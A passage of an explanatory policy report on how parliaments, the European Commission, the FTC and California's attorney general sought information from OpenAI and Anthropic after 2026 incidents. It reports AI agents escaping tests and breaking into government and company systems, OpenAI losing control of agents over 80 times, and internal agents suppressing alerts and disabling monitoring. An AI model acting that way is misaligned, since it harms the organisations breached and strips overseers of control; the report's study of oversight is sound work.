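Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September and didn't mention the breach. At the hearing, Kwon told the committee that Altman hadn't known about it at the time, although others in the company had. If that is right, OpenAI's security team had known for weeks that an agent had broken into a government system, and nobody had told the chief executive before the meeting. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this without asking, and OpenAI had little reason to volunteer it.

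Kwon gave two reasons for the delay in telling Australia, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, and its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with their technical counterparts. Kwon called both decisions mistakes. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

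OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that it was up to them whether to notify the authorities of an incident, and both said they would support a legal duty to report. Kwon complained that OpenAI had been left to invent its own standard. The admission that reporting is voluntary is probably the most useful of the concessions to a legislator, because it means that the number of known incidents depends on which ones developers choose to report.

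He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet, and tells affected parties about an incident before it fully understands what happened. He said this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. If so, OpenAI had cut its delay from weeks to days, but one case reported under intense public scrutiny doesn't show that it will always be so quick.

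Other answers were too vague to check. Kwon said that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to improving alignment (getting models to do what people intend) had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". The reports give no earlier figure and don't explain what counts as alignment work. Asked whether agents could hack critical infrastructure such as gas plants, he said it would depend on the operator's security, according to the Russian-language report *Google и OpenAI требуют от Австралии обойти авторское право* (2026).

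Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified by video link that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. The committee had no way to repeat the search.

### What the Australian committee achieved

The committee wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October with early recommendations. On 10 November the government announced that it would require frontier developers to report incidents promptly and allow independent evaluation of their models, under a new AI safety regulator. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that the government said these measures aligned with the committee's advice.

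It's hard to tell how much the committee influenced them, but the breach itself probably did more to change policy. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that an adviser in Albanese's office had marked up a copy of the letter before the committee sent it. David Pocock, an independent senator, complained that the committee was serving "a political purpose". Briskey and her co-chair insisted that it was working independently. The government had also commissioned its own rapid review of the breach and accepted all 18 recommendations, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. One of these was to consider a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model causing harm.

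The committee's final report, published by 24 November, contains 46 recommendations. It proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems, setting deadlines for reporting incidents, and creating a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. It also recommends that when companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators should not be able to use that information to penalise them. Regulators could still investigate independently. This might make companies more candid, but it could also make it harder to penalise them in the cases they know most about. None of the recommendations has legal force, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

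Parliament got some of its best evidence by asking the government instead of OpenAI. Senator Fatima Payman requested the official correspondence about the breach, and on 23 November the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They show how slowly the warning moved through the Australian government, and that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Because ministers answer to Parliament, this route avoids the problem of getting evidence from a company abroad. But the only company records it can produce are those the company has already sent to officials, which wouldn't have included OpenAI's internal discussions between June and September.

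### Select committees in the UK

The House of Commons gives its select committees the power "to send for persons, papers and records". They normally invite witnesses, and can issue a formal order if someone refuses. Disobeying the order can be contempt, but the House stopped imposing fines centuries ago and has not jailed anyone since 1880. In April 2019 it found Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, in contempt for refusing to appear before a committee. It admonished him by resolution, and three months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. In 2022 the Commons Committee of Privileges recommended making refusal a criminal offence, which a court would punish.

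In 2018 the UK Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg to testify about disinformation and the misuse of Facebook users' data, but Facebook sent other executives. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, warned that he would issue a formal summons the next time Zuckerberg entered the UK, but Zuckerberg stayed away. In November 2018 Collins and legislators from eight other countries questioned a Facebook vice-president beside an empty chair with Zuckerberg's name in front of it. The committee later accused Zuckerberg of contempt, but the accusation had no practical consequence.

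The same committee had much more success with a witness who was in London. Ted Kramer ran Six4Three, an American app company that was suing Facebook in California. Through the case, it had obtained internal Facebook documents, which a Californian court had sealed. In November 2018, while Kramer was visiting on business, Collins sent the serjeant-at-arms to his hotel with an order to produce the documents. When Kramer hesitated, officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he risked a fine and imprisonment. He handed the documents over, even though the Commons had not carried out either threat in more than a century, and the committee published about 250 pages in December.

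That precedent matters for Google DeepMind because its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is based in London. A committee could order him to attend without waiting for him to visit, and he couldn't avoid the order just by staying at home, as Altman and Amodei could.

British committees have so far relied on invitations to AI developers. In February 2025 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Google, Meta, TikTok and X, but mainly about misinformation on their platforms. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee turned to AI safety in September 2026, after the summer's incidents. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether safety testing before release should be compulsory. LBC reported in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*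 that MPs had "summoned" the companies, but the committee's letters only invited them to appear and asked for written answers in advance.

All four companies sent a witness on 13 October, and xAI was not invited. UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) names the witnesses as Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta. Three of them had "policy" in their job titles, so they were better placed to explain what rules their companies wanted than why an agent had escaped a test. Booth-Smith also sits in the House of Lords, and a Commons committee can't summon a peer.

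The committee partly made up for this by hearing critics first. Its opening panel included two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, and MPs then put the panel's evidence to the companies. Former employees can tell a committee what to ask, which is especially useful when it has no internal documents.

The chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that the session had exposed "disarray among the tech giants" over safety rules. He added that senior officials had admitted the government had not yet decided how or when to act, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Both points are useful to MPs preparing legislation, but neither adds a new fact about a model or an incident. The committee has since opened a long-term inquiry and promised to return to unanswered questions, so it could still demand documents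 if the companies' answers are inadequate.

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

In May 2019 the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons subpoenaed Zuckerberg and Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, to appear at a hearing in Ottawa. Neither came. The committee responded with a summons that would take effect if either of them entered Canada. The House can take stronger action against people in Canada. In April 2024 it called Kristian Firth, a government contractor who had failed to answer a committee's questions, to stand in the chamber for a reprimand and further questioning. It had last done this to a private citizen in 1913.

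OpenAI's most serious confrontation in Canada was with ministers. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Employees had discussed telling the police, but the company decided the account didn't meet its threshold for doing so.

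Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, called OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa. The press described this as a summons, although a minister has no power to compel a company to attend a meeting. OpenAI's representatives came on 24 February, and Solomon said afterwards that he was disappointed they had brought no substantial new safety measures. Two days later, OpenAI wrote to him that it had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police, and promised a direct line of contact with Canadian law enforcement. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first, and said that it would have reported the first under its new rules. Altman apologised to the town in April.

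This is better evidence of actual power than the Australian hearing, because OpenAI changed its policy within two days of a minister's public complaint. However, no legally binding instrument was involved, and public anger about the deaths and the threat of new legislation may have influenced OpenAI as much as Solomon did.

### The European Parliament and New York City Council

The European Parliament can't compel a company to testify. Its ordinary committees can only invite witnesses. It can also set up temporary committees of inquiry under Article 226 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but these investigate breaches or maladministration in applying EU law, and they can't penalize a private witness who refuses to testify. In 2012 the Parliament proposed stronger powers, including sanctions, but it never got the consent the treaty requires from the Commission and the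 national governments in the Council. Those institutions would have been the most likely targets of an inquiry.

The European Parliament can bar a company's lobbyists from its buildings. It barred Monsanto's in 2017, when the company refused to attend a hearing on its weedkiller, and Amazon's in 2024, after the company declined invitations to discuss its warehouses. Neither dispute was about AI models. Losing its access passes might inconvenience a frontier developer trying to influence EU legislation more than an Australian fine would.

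An invitation can also work where a threatened summons fails. Zuckerberg went to Brussels in May 2018, while he was still refusing to go to London. The EU's new data protection law would take effect within days, so he had good reason to court EU legislators. But party leaders asked all their questions before he answered any, so he could choose which ones to address.

New York City Council has stronger legal powers to obtain evidence than the European Parliament. The city's charter lets council committees require people to testify under oath and produce documents, and a state court can enforce a subpoena. On 5 October 2026 the council heard from AI companies and recently departed employees about the technology's risks, as KSAT reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). A developer with an office in the city would struggle to argue that it was outside the council's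 jurisdiction, but it could object that a question was unrelated to the council's responsibilities.

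## The European Commission's demands for information

The European Commission can make a developer answer questions, which the European Parliament can't do. The Commission addresses its demands to the company instead of a witness, so it matters less that the people who know the answers are in California. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and a company that ignores the Commission risks a fine based on its worldwide turnover.

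The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. By early December it had demanded information from more than 30 AI companies and had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. It had not announced any step beyond that.

### From a request to a fine

The Commission checks whether companies meet duties that have applied since August 2025, a year before it could enforce them. Under Article 53 of the Act, providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

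Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company for the documents it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. A company could therefore object to a question that has nothing to do with its duties under the Act. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request, but it doesn't have to. The Act's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

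If a developer answers a request for information inadequately, the European Commission has legal grounds to evaluate the model under Article 92, which is a more intrusive step. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the national governments. The AI Office can skip the request for information if, for example, the scientific panel has warned of a systemic risk.

Article 93 covers changes to a model and its withdrawal, under oddly uneven conditions. The European Commission can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation, but this provision doesn't mention Article 55. So if the Commission thought that OpenAI had assessed the risks of its agents badly, it would have to evaluate a model before it could require OpenAI to reduce those risks. It could restrict or withdraw the model without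 an evaluation if this was "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably expect it to try something milder first.

The European Commission can impose fines under Article 101 at each of these stages, including when a provider refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure under Article 93, but it must always show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The European Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how they work and took effect on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model or require changes without opening proceedings, so proceedings add little to its power to investigate.

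Once the Commission has opened proceedings and sent its preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to reply and can see the documents in the Commission's file. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, not counting supporting evidence. If the Commission decides against a fine, it closes the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case later, for instance if it based that decision on misleading information.

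The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case, but the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the end of the breach. The five years start again whenever it takes an investigative step, such as sending a request for information. For a breach that ended in July 2026, a request in November 2026 would move the deadline from July 2031 to November 2031. Further steps could extend it to July 2036, or later if the case went to court.

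In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission could not give itself this power through an implementing regulation.

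### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

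Some of the requests were about safety and security and went to developers of the most advanced models. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that these requests covered how companies stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She later told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*).

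Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. Virkkunen said the Commission had sent no request to some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. A developer could therefore avoid a formal demand by cooperating early, and the number of requests understates how much information the Commission was asking for.

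The other requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that these companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen said these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Only a few companies build frontier models, so most of the recipients were probably smaller developers.

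### Does a "simple request" bind the recipient?

Mätzler reports that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". In some other areas of EU law, such as competition law and the Digital Services Act, a company may decline to answer a simple request from the Commission but must obey a formal decision.

The AI Act now gives the AI Office the same choice, but only for AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots that are built on a model. The change comes from a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* includes the AI Office's new enforcement powers among the law's changes. The new article, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, lets the AI Office act "by simple request or by decision". According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, a simple request must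 warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers, while a decision must also warn of fines for incomplete ones and mention the right to go to court.

The August requests were probably made under Article 91, which covers requests about models. They went to model providers, and Mätzler says that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and the Digital Omnibus left its binding wording in place. Virkkunen had also said in June that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

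The August requests were therefore binding despite their title, and they count as a use of the Commission's power. A company that ignored one might still argue that the title had reasonably led it to think a reply was voluntary, and so it had not acted intentionally or negligently. That argument would be weak if the request included the warning of fines that Article 91 requires.

The Commission seems to allow for misunderstandings. According to Euractiv, it can follow an unanswered request with a second request, after which the company risks a fine. Article 101 doesn't require a reminder, but sending one would make a fine easier to defend in court.

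The Commission has weaker means of forcing late answers about AI models than about AI systems. If the provider of an AI system disobeys a decision demanding information, Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* allows periodic penalty payments, which build up until the provider complies. For models, Article 101 mentions such payments in explaining how to set the amount of a penalty, but it grants only the power to impose fines. A model developer that delayed would probably face one fine at the end of formal proceedings instead of a penalty that grew every day.

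### Questions about the summer's incidents

The Commission first heard about the incidents without using its new powers. On 31 July, two days before those powers took effect, officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public. One official said they would see whether they needed to "follow up more formally", The Financial Express reported. Both companies later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report.

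It's unclear when OpenAI and Anthropic received their first formal request. They may have been among the companies that received the safety questions in August, or among those the Commission left out, since both were already discussing the incidents with its officials. If they were left out, their first request probably came in September or October, after the AI Office had read the voluntary documents. This would fit Bloomberg's report, based on anonymous sources, that the Commission contacted both companies in October about the incidents.

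Virkkunen gave a later date for the detailed questions. On Monday 9 November she told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent the questions on Friday 6 November (ECO). She is the better source for the date because she was speaking on the record, three days after the event. She also said that companies had already answered the earlier requests about testing and monitoring, and that the AI Office was analysing their replies.

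The November questions were much more specific than those in August. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A Commission spokesperson gave these details to the news outlet Rapporteur, as reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

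The question about monitoring may have come from the scientific panel. The European Commission had called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable ones).

KultureGeek reports that the Commission had sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November. These must be the replies to the November questions, since Virkkunen had already said that the earlier replies had arrived. The companies therefore took 18 days, only slightly less than the 21 days OpenAI took to answer Casar's letter, which had no legal force. The Commission has not said what deadline it set.

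| Date in 2026 | Recipients | Subject | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Unnamed developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release | Received by 9 November; contents not public |
| Around 24 August | More than 30 companies | Copyright and training data | Not public |
| August to October; exact date unclear | OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably the same safety subjects as in August, and possibly the incidents | Apparently received by 9 November; contents not public |
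| 6 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | The incidents, the companies' response and the difficulty of monitoring new models | Received on 24 November; contents not public |

### The planned proceedings

Several reports in October suggested that the Commission had already opened a case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico said that the Commission had opened an investigation and that Virkkunen had confirmed this at a summit in Dublin. But in the passage of her speech that Constantin quotes, Virkkunen said only that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests for information.

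The Commission was making inquiries but had not opened formal proceedings. Virkkunen made this fairly clear in Lisbon in November. When asked what might happen next, she said that the first actions are always requests for information, and that the Commission could also open investigations.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's report is credible because it cites several people familiar with the matter and the Commission did not deny it. But as of 4 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings or accused either company of breaking the law.

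Bloomberg's sources also said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research, which could be the basis for a legal case. However, the AI Act exempts some research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers models in testing. In such a case, the Commission could focus on what the companies did to prevent an escape, and would need their internal risk assessments as evidence. The November questions about changes to risk assessment would help, because a company that describes its improvements also reveals what it was not doing before.

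In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own means of checking those claims, for example about computing power and test results. Requests for information can't solve that problem, because the answers are also declarations by the provider.

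### What the Commission has learned

Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published any of the replies. The Commission has to protect business secrets and would not normally publish evidence during an investigation, so the replies may still have been informative. But outsiders can't yet point to anything the Commission learned only because it had the power to demand an answer. The public has so far learned more from the Australian hearing, where OpenAI had no clear legal duty to appear.

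The planned proceedings are weak evidence that the replies contained something important. Bloomberg's report came out less than two weeks after the companies answered the November questions. Officials might have found something in the replies in that time, but they could equally have based their plan on what OpenAI, Anthropic and METR had already published.

There is better evidence that informal requests were not enough. Some companies had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright, and the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the incidents insufficient. In May the Commission's spokesman described "good exchanges" with Anthropic, but these had not led to access to Mythos either (KFGO).

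A binding request makes it riskier for a company to leave something out. If OpenAI reported incidents to the Commission in November in reply to such a request, and a journalist later found one it had left out, the Commission could ask whether the reply was incomplete and take steps towards a fine. OpenAI would face no such penalty under Article 91 for an omission from documents it had volunteered.

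The threat of a fine has less effect when the company hasn't detected an incident. The Commission could then fine the company for an incomplete reply only by showing that it had been negligent, for example by failing to search its own logs.

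## Subpoenas from US federal and state enforcers

Unlike the European Commission, American enforcers can't fine a developer on their own authority for an incomplete reply. If a company ignores a demand from the FTC or a state attorney general, the enforcer has to ask a judge to order compliance. Even so, California's subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September 2026 has led further than any Commission demand, because the state sued the company less than seven weeks later.

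### The FTC's two instruments

The FTC uses a civil investigative demand to build a possible case against a company. It can ask for documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. Once the commissioners have authorised an investigation, which can cover a whole industry, a single commissioner can sign each demand.

The FTC uses 6(b) orders, named after a section of the FTC Act, to conduct studies. It can make a company answer written questions about its business without suspecting it of wrongdoing. It usually sends the same questions to several companies and publishes a report that leaves out their trade secrets. A 6(b) order doesn't let the FTC question an executive in person, but the agency can start an investigation based on what it learns.

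A company can contest either instrument. Its lawyers must first discuss their objections with FTC staff, and can then petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. They normally have 20 days to file. The Commission therefore rules on objections to its own demands, and it usually rejects them. Petitions are public, so filing one reveals that the company is under investigation. In October 2026, the FTC sent orders to airlines, ride-hailing firms and others that required them to talk to FTC lawyers within 14 days and answer within 45, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*.

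If the company still refuses, the FTC has to go to a federal court. In *ICC v. Brimson* (1894) the Supreme Court held that under the Constitution only judges, not administrative agencies, can fine or jail people for defying an agency's demands. The company therefore risks punishment for contempt only once it disobeys the judge. The FTC Act does set a daily penalty for an overdue 6(b) report, but the government has to sue to collect it, and it is now roughly $700, a sum that a frontier developer would hardly notice. The more important power, which Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) points to, is to ask a court to compel an answer after the deadline.

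Courts seldom side with a company that refuses an agency's demand for information. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a judge should enforce the demand if the agency has authority over the subject, the request isn't too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. A developer could delay the FTC by refusing, but it would probably lose in court.

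A company normally can't sue first to stop a demand. One federal judge made an exception in August 2025 and blocked a civil investigative demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, finding that the FTC had probably issued it to punish the group's reporting. The FTC appealed. Anthropic might consider a similar argument, since it has told investors it expects disproportionate government scrutiny. But it would need evidence that the FTC was retaliating for something Anthropic had said, and that would be harder to show because OpenAI received a demand on the same day.

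### What the FTC has demanded from AI developers

The FTC first used its powers on OpenAI in July 2023, when it sent the company a civil investigative demand of about 20 pages, which *The Washington Post* published. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had harmed people through ChatGPT's false statements about them, and whether its data security was adequate. It also asked how the company trained its models, how it assessed risks before a release, and what had happened in March 2023, when a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Altman complained that the demand had leaked and said OpenAI would cooperate.

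The FTC is not known to have brought a case against OpenAI, agreed a settlement or announced that it had closed the investigation. It may have obtained useful documents, but it has no duty to say so. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they didn't "unduly burden AI innovation". The OpenAI investigation was an obvious candidate for that review.

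The 6(b) orders have produced more public information. In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. A year later its staff published a report on three of them: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. According to the report, the cloud companies had gained rights to consult on the developers' decisions and see confidential information, and the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The study was about competition, so it added little on safety.

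On 11 September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to seven companies, requiring them to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Four were frontier developers or their parent companies (Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the others were Instagram, Snap and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they enforce age limits and how they make money from users' attention. It appears not to have published a report by early December 2026. That isn't unusually slow, since the FTC took almost four years to report on the 6(b) orders it sent to social media companies in 2020.

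The FTC's current investigation is about enforcement. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency began it earlier in 2026, confirmed it on 30 September, and issued civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. PYMNTS also dates the demands to 14 October, but says that Axios reported them on 9 October, five days before they were issued. The Axios story, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), came out on 15 October.

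Each demand is more than 50 pages long, over twice the length of the 2023 demand. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, which Casar and Hawley had wanted from OpenAI. It also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies. These would let the FTC's lawyers compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew, which is the usual way to prove deception. A false promise about how carefully the company tests its agents would fit consumer law much better than the break-ins.

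FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson already seems to have a view of what caused the incidents. He told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems carrying out instructions rather than acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). If he is right, developers will find it harder to blame incidents on unpredictable model behavior.

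On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that individuals at other AI companies received demands too, but a spokesperson wouldn't say which companies, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's executives are among them. The same day, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects to change anything.

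METR is also under investigation, although it builds no models. The FTC plans to send demands to outside organisations later, and METR's files could show what OpenAI let its reviewers see and what it withheld. But developers admit outside evaluators voluntarily, and they may admit fewer if enforcers can obtain the evaluators' notes.

By 4 November the FTC had not taken either company to court or announced a date for the testimony. Neither company is known to have petitioned against the demands. OpenAI told Axios that it would work constructively with the FTC.

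Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October. In the week before the demands went out, the group told all AI companies to report incidents to the government immediately and to fix the problems. It isn't clear which law, if any, would let the group punish a company that didn't comply, so the instruction is best treated as a request from people who hold subpoena powers in their other roles.

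### California's subpoena and lawsuit

State attorneys general have similar investigative powers. California's attorney general can subpoena documents, written answers and testimony under the state's Government Code before deciding whether to sue.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and then served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The subpoena covered the attack and other cybersecurity incidents and risks. Bonta most likely served it on 30 September. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that he served it "yesterday". The office's website dates the announcement to late on 30 September, but the text refers to September as "last month", so the office probably wrote it for release on 1 October.

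OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information. According to the complaint that Bonta later filed, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The article doesn't say whether OpenAI gave the figure in response to the subpoena. Still, of the facts made public about the incidents so far, this figure is the most likely to have come out because an authority had the power to demand it.

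Bonta considered OpenAI's answers incomplete. His office said that nobody knows the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, did so in October against the gaming platform Roblox after what she called incomplete replies about child safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Instead, Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The lawsuit may get him the same documents, because each side can demand evidence from the other and a judge can punish a refusal.

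Bonta's case rests on two old legal grounds: California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which lets the state stop conduct that endangers a community, such as pollution. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office argues that the attack was foreseeable. It says OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models in testing, assured the public that it was watching them closely, and then missed or ignored signs that agents had got out in the weeks before the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The review by METR and Redwood Research had not settled that point.

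Much of the rest comes from OpenAI's own publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions an October report that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research paper a month later which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A developer that published less would have given Bonta less material, which gives developers a reason to publish less even though the state wants openness.

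The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, including how it tests its models, and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But California courts can also count each misleading statement to a customer as a violation, and ChatGPT has so many customers that the total could be much higher. The order to change its testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, however the court counts violations.

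OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The objection has merit, since Anthropic's agents also broke into outside companies, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

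Other states sued OpenAI first, mostly over ChatGPT's effect on its users. On 14 October, the day of the FTC's demands, eight attorneys general filed separate consumer-protection cases, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. They accuse the company of misleading parents and exposing children to dangerous advice. Arkansas went further than the rest, asking a court to restrict advanced testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards, and seeking $10,000 per violation, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026).

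| Date | Enforcer and instrument | Frontier developers | Known outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | FTC, civil investigative demand | OpenAI | None announced |
| January 2024 | FTC, 6(b) orders on AI partnerships | Alphabet, Anthropic, OpenAI | Staff report in January 2025 |
| September 2025 | FTC, 6(b) orders on companion chatbots | Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Apparently no report yet |
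| About 30 September 2026 | California, investigative subpoena | OpenAI | Partial answers, then a lawsuit on 16 November |
| 14 October 2026 | FTC, civil investigative demands for documents | OpenAI, Anthropic | None announced |
| 26 October 2026 | FTC, demands for testimony | Anthropic executives; others unnamed | None announced |

### Why California didn't use its AI law

California already had a law about frontier developers, but the title page of Bonta's complaint doesn't cite it. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state's Office of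 Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and they must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

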